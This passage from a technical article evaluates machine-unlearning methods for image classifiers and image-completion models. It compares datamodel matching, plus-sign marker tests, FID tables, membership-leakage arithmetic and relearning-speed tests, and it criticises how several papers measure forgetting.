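Suppose a classifier prefers the correct label for a picture by a margin of 6. The picture's own presence in the training data accounts for 1.5 of this, and two similar pictures in the forget set account for 0.8 and 0.7. If all three are removed, the predicted margin is 3. A developer who counted only the picture's own effect would aim for 4.5 and remove too little of the forget set's influence. In the experiments, this shortcut worked for forget sets chosen at random, whose pictures are mostly unrelated, but not for forget sets of related pictures.

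The developer then trains the original model on the forget set and a sample of the retain set to bring its outputs close to h(x). Georgiev and colleagues call the whole procedure datamodel matching. They tested it on image classifiers by comparing the outputs of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones.

When given perfect targets, taken from models that had actually been retrained, the training step closely matched those models with less than 5% of the computation of full retraining. A model trained from scratch needed more than 60% to do as well on the forget set. Estimated targets worked nearly as well as perfect ones, whereas earlier methods often did worse overall than leaving the model unchanged. For some retained and unseen pictures, the outputs still differed from the retrained model's.

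This evidence suggests that relabelling falls short because of its targets, at least in classifiers, and that further training can reproduce a retrained model's outputs when it has the right targets. But the percentages exclude the computation needed to estimate the datamodels, for which Georgiev and colleagues trained between 1,000 and 40,000 models for CIFAR-10. A company would save computation overall only if it handled many deletion requests. Another method estimated the weights with a thousandth of the computation, but the resulting models matched retraining less closely.

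The estimates would be even harder to make for an image generator, because the gap in the garden picture contains 49,152 numbers rather than the single number of a classifier's margin. A diffusion model can also fill the same gap in many ways. Averaging the predicted pictures would bring back the blur that squared error produces, so the datamodel would have to predict either a distribution of pictures or the diffusion model's noise predictions at each step.

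### Planting a marker

Varshney and Torra get around the missing target by adding a row of plus signs, which a retrained model would never draw, to the centre of each picture in the forget set. They use the same marker in their rerun of the baselines. After the model has trained on the altered pictures and unlearned them, they give it only the borders and check whether it draws plus signs in the centre. Nothing in a photograph's border suggests plus signs, so any that appear must come from the altered pictures.

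Their own unlearning method first uses gradient ascent until the model's forget-set outputs are far enough from the original ones, then trains the model on the retain set alone. They compared it with other methods on an autoencoder, a model that compresses and rebuilds pictures, that was small enough to retrain without one CIFAR-10 class. The table gives the FID between each model's completions and the retrained model's, so lower is better on both the forget and retain sets.

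| Method | Forget set, ordinary | Retain set, ordinary | Forget set, with plus signs | Retain set, with plus signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 209.3 | 175.7 | 237.7 | 210.1 |
| Embedded noise | 103.3 | 63.4 | 123.6 | 74.2 |
| Further training on the retain set | 12.6 | 3.8 | 46.9 | 3.8 |
| Varshney and Torra | 12.1 | 4.8 | 16.2 | 6.1 |

The result for embedded noise supports their objection. On both sets, its completions were much further from the retrained model's than were those of a model that had only trained further on the retain set.

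On ordinary pictures, however, further training alone came almost as close to the retrained model as the unlearning method did. The forgotten class probably had little influence on the completions to begin with, so any method had little to remove. With plus signs as a marker, the gap between the two methods widened to about 31 points. The marker is useful because it creates an influence large enough to measure.

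On the larger models, Varshney and Torra had no retrained model for comparison. They judged whether the marker survived by looking at sample pictures, and report that their method removed it from VQ-GAN's output. Other methods often left faint traces, even in completions of retained pictures. Varshney and Torra don't give the share of outputs that contained plus signs, which would have been a more direct measure than FID. A model that returned only static would also pass the visual check, because static contains no plus signs, but it wouldn't behave like a retrained model.

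For the diffusion model, they measured the distance to the original model, which had not yet seen any plus signs. With the 128 × 128 pixel gap, their method had an FID of 14.0 on the forget set, against 101.8 for embedded noise. But the original model had trained on the same photographs without the plus signs. A low FID therefore shows that the model has returned to its state before it saw the plus signs, not that it has forgotten the photographs.

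Their results on ordinary pictures raise the same doubt. After unlearning with their method, VQ-GAN had an FID of 14.5 on the forget set and 14.3 on the retain set, with inception scores of 20.5 and 19.4. Li and colleagues reported an FID of 14.4 on both sets for a VQ-GAN that had unlearned nothing, with inception scores of 20.6 and 19.4. A model that generalised well without the forgotten classes might score nearly the same, but so would a model that had forgotten nothing. Only the marker test is evidence that the method removed something from VQ-GAN, and a pattern added in brief extra training may be easier to remove than what the model learned in its original training.

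Varshney and Torra also offer an (ε, δ) guarantee, but it gives no reason to think that the data has been forgotten. After T steps of gradient ascent with step size η and gradient norms of at most G, they give ε = 0 and δ = η(T + 1)G². This δ is smallest at T = 0, before any unlearning, and grows with every step. The derivation bounds how much the loss changes from the original model, although the definition concerns the difference from a retrained one. It also assumes a convex loss.

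### A single picture in a class that stays

The photographer wants the model to forget one picture without forgetting gardens in general. Varshney and Torra tested a similar case by making the CIFAR-10 autoencoder forget between 20% and 75% of the pictures in two classes, again with plus signs. In the sample pictures, their method removed the signs most completely.

The scores don't confirm this. On the forget set, the FID from the retrained model is between 109.7 and 110.1 for all five methods, whether 20% or 75% of the pictures were to be forgotten. Even gradient ascent, which was far worse than the rest in the whole-class test, scores 109.7. Such similar scores probably reflect a difference between the sets of pictures being compared, such as plus signs in only one of them, so we can't use them to tell which method forgot more. The retain-set scores, which measure quality rather than forgetting,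 do favour the proposed method, with 9.7 at 75% against about 14 to 15 for the others.

### Damage outside both sets

A retrained model would still have trained on the classes in neither the forget set nor the retain set, so it should complete their images about as well as the original. Varshney and Torra tested 50 such classes per model. The table gives the FID for the 128 × 128 pixel gap, measured against the original model's output. Lower is better.

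| Method | VQ-GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 36.7 | 49.4 |
| Noise target | 27.9 | 56.5 |
| Random Encoder | 12.6 | 26.2 |
| Embedded noise | 26.3 | 79.1 |
| Varshney and Torra | 12.4 | 12.7 |

The original table calls the noise target "Random label". The paper's list of baselines describes this method as training with Gaussian noise as the ground-truth image, so it is different from the random class labels used for classifiers.

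The diffusion result for embedded noise is the most serious. Classes outside both the forget and retain sets scored 79.1. In Varshney and Torra's other tests at this gap size, the same method scored 102 to 114 on the forget set and 14 to 18 on the retain set, so 79.1 is much closer to the forget scores than to the retain scores. The encoder had apparently learned to produce noise for most scenes except those that the retain term protected. A company that tested only its forget and retain sets would miss this damage, which could affect most of its users' pictures.

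The retain set in these experiments covered only 50 of the 365 scene classes. A broader set would presumably protect more, as long as the developer could still use the data. The low scores for Varshney and Torra's method show that it did little damage, but an untouched model would do at least as well on this test.

### Rebuilding the picture from the noise

Li and colleagues also tested whether the noise in the gap might still contain a disguised version of the picture, using VQ-GAN. They first had the unlearned model fill the centre of each picture. They then discarded the real border and had the original model rebuild the surroundings from that centre alone. If the noise carried information about the original picture, the original model might use it to recover the rest of the scene.

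For comparison, they repeated both rounds with the original model alone. The table gives the scores of the rebuilt pictures against the real ones.

| Model that filled the centre | FID, forget set | FID, retain set | CLIP similarity, forget set | CLIP similarity, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.0 | 36.1 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Unlearned | 156.7 | 36.7 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Pictures rebuilt from the unlearned model's output were far worse on the forget set, but the retain-set scores barely changed. Li and colleagues conclude that the noise is uncorrelated with the real forget-set pictures.

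The test supports only the claim that the original VQ-GAN can't rebuild the pictures from this noise. That model was never trained to interpret noise, and a network trained to do so might recover some information from it. The benchmark is also undemanding, since even pictures rebuilt from centres that the original model had filled in had a CLIP similarity of only 0.49.

More importantly, the test uses only a patch of pixels from the unlearned model, not its parameters, and the original model performs the remaining steps. If a company left its model unchanged but added a filter that recognised forget-set borders and returned static, the patches would look the same and pass the test with the same score, even though the model's parameters still reflected the photographer's picture.

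Embedded noise leaves the decoder untouched, so the decoder still contains whatever it learned from the forget set. In classifiers, Gao and colleagues could check for this kind of leftover information by training a new final layer on the frozen features. An equivalent test for an image-completion model would be to freeze the unlearned encoder, train a new decoder on it, and compare the restorations with those from a retrained encoder.

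### How the output reveals who was forgotten

Static can reveal who asked to be forgotten. The signal is stronger when the model rarely returns static for other pictures. Suppose one picture in 1,000 is in the forget set, and the model returns static for 99% of those pictures and 0.01% of all others. Among 100,000 pictures, it would return static for 99 forgotten pictures and about 10 others. Someone who sees static can then be about 91% sure that the picture was in the forget set, up from 0.1% before the test.

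How much a noise output reveals also depends on what the model forgot. If a company unlearned whole classes, as Li and colleagues did, the noise would point only to a class, but when the forget set is a single photograph, it points to the person in it.

Some membership tests miss this problem. Georgiev and colleagues describe a strong one called U-LiRA. An attacker sees a model's output and guesses whether the input was a forgotten example or one the model had never seen. A model that gave random answers to everything would pass, because its outputs would look the same for both groups. Their own measure compares the unlearned model's outputs with those of retrained models, so useless output counts as a failure.

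A model's parameters can reveal what was erased even when its output doesn't. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* that the changes unlearning makes to a text-to-image or text-to-video model can show which concepts its publisher erased. If those concepts were people who had asked for privacy, for example, the unlearning itself would disclose who they were.

### How quickly the content returns

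In a relearning test, a researcher trains the unlearned model on the forgotten data again and measures how fast it recovers, to find out whether its parameters still make that data easier to learn. The right comparison is the speed of a model retrained without that data, because a model trained on many gardens will quickly learn the photographer's garden even if it was never in the training data.

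Mandal and Gottwald made this comparison for image generators unlearned with UNO, a method that does not use relabelling. On handwritten digits, the unlearned model recovered more slowly than a model trained only on the retain set, which suggests that the forgotten digit was gone. On celebrity faces, the unlearned model recovered faster, so some of the forgotten data was apparently still encoded. Both unlearned models had stopped producing the unwanted images, and the difference appeared only with further training.

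They also ran a membership inference attack based on the loss, and found that unlearning did not change the privacy risk compared with the original model. This is evidence against new leaks, but the attack also showed no sign of the removal that the digit experiment suggested, so it is of little use for checking whether the data is gone.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* scores how quickly a model relearns the forget set. The score is the sum, over all relearning steps, of the model's error on the forget set minus the lowest error that training can reach. Suppose two models both start 0.8 above the lowest error. One falls to 0.3, 0.1 and 0, for a total of 1.2. The other falls to 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, for a total of 2.0. An accuracy test before relearning could not distinguish them, but the first relearns faster, which suggests it retained more of the data.

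Image classifiers trained on random labels were more vulnerable to relearning than those unlearned with the paper's own method. SalUn was more resistant, but its accuracy was poor. When the classifiers had to forget a random 30% of Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy on the retain set was 93.0% for the retrained model, 76.0% with random labels and 56.9% with SalUn. A damaged model may relearn slowly because it learns everything slowly, so a long delay doesn't prove that the data was removed. The paper treats a longer delay as better, which could reward damage to the model. Matching the retrained model's delay would be a safer goal.

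The same paper tested Stable Diffusion after attempts to remove nudity. SalUn alone left a nudity score of 0.50 on test prompts, based on the share of generated images that a detector flagged, and a relearning delay of 530. Adding gradient ascent and random parameter changes halved the nudity score to 0.25, but the delay fell to 507, meaning the model relearned the content sooner. The delay fell by less than 5%, so the result shows at most that better suppression did not remove the content more thoroughly.

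Recovery after training on unrelated data is stronger evidence that a model kept the erased information than recovery after training on the erased data itself. Showing the model a picture again supplies at least some of the information needed to reproduce it, but if the picture returns after training on something else, the information must have come mainly from the old parameters. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that George and colleagues found further training on arbitrary concepts revived erased content with every unlearning method they examined. Deng and colleagues conclude from recent studies that erased concepts are often suppressed rather than removed, and can return after harmless further training.

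This matters even without an attacker, because companies and users routinely train image models further. A model could pass every output test on the day of release, and the content could still return in a customer's retrained version. However, these experiments concern named concepts in text-to-image models, and such concepts are learned from many training pictures. A single photograph may leave a weaker trace in an image-completion model. Checking this would require relearning tests on image-completion models unlearned with noise and retained-sample targets.
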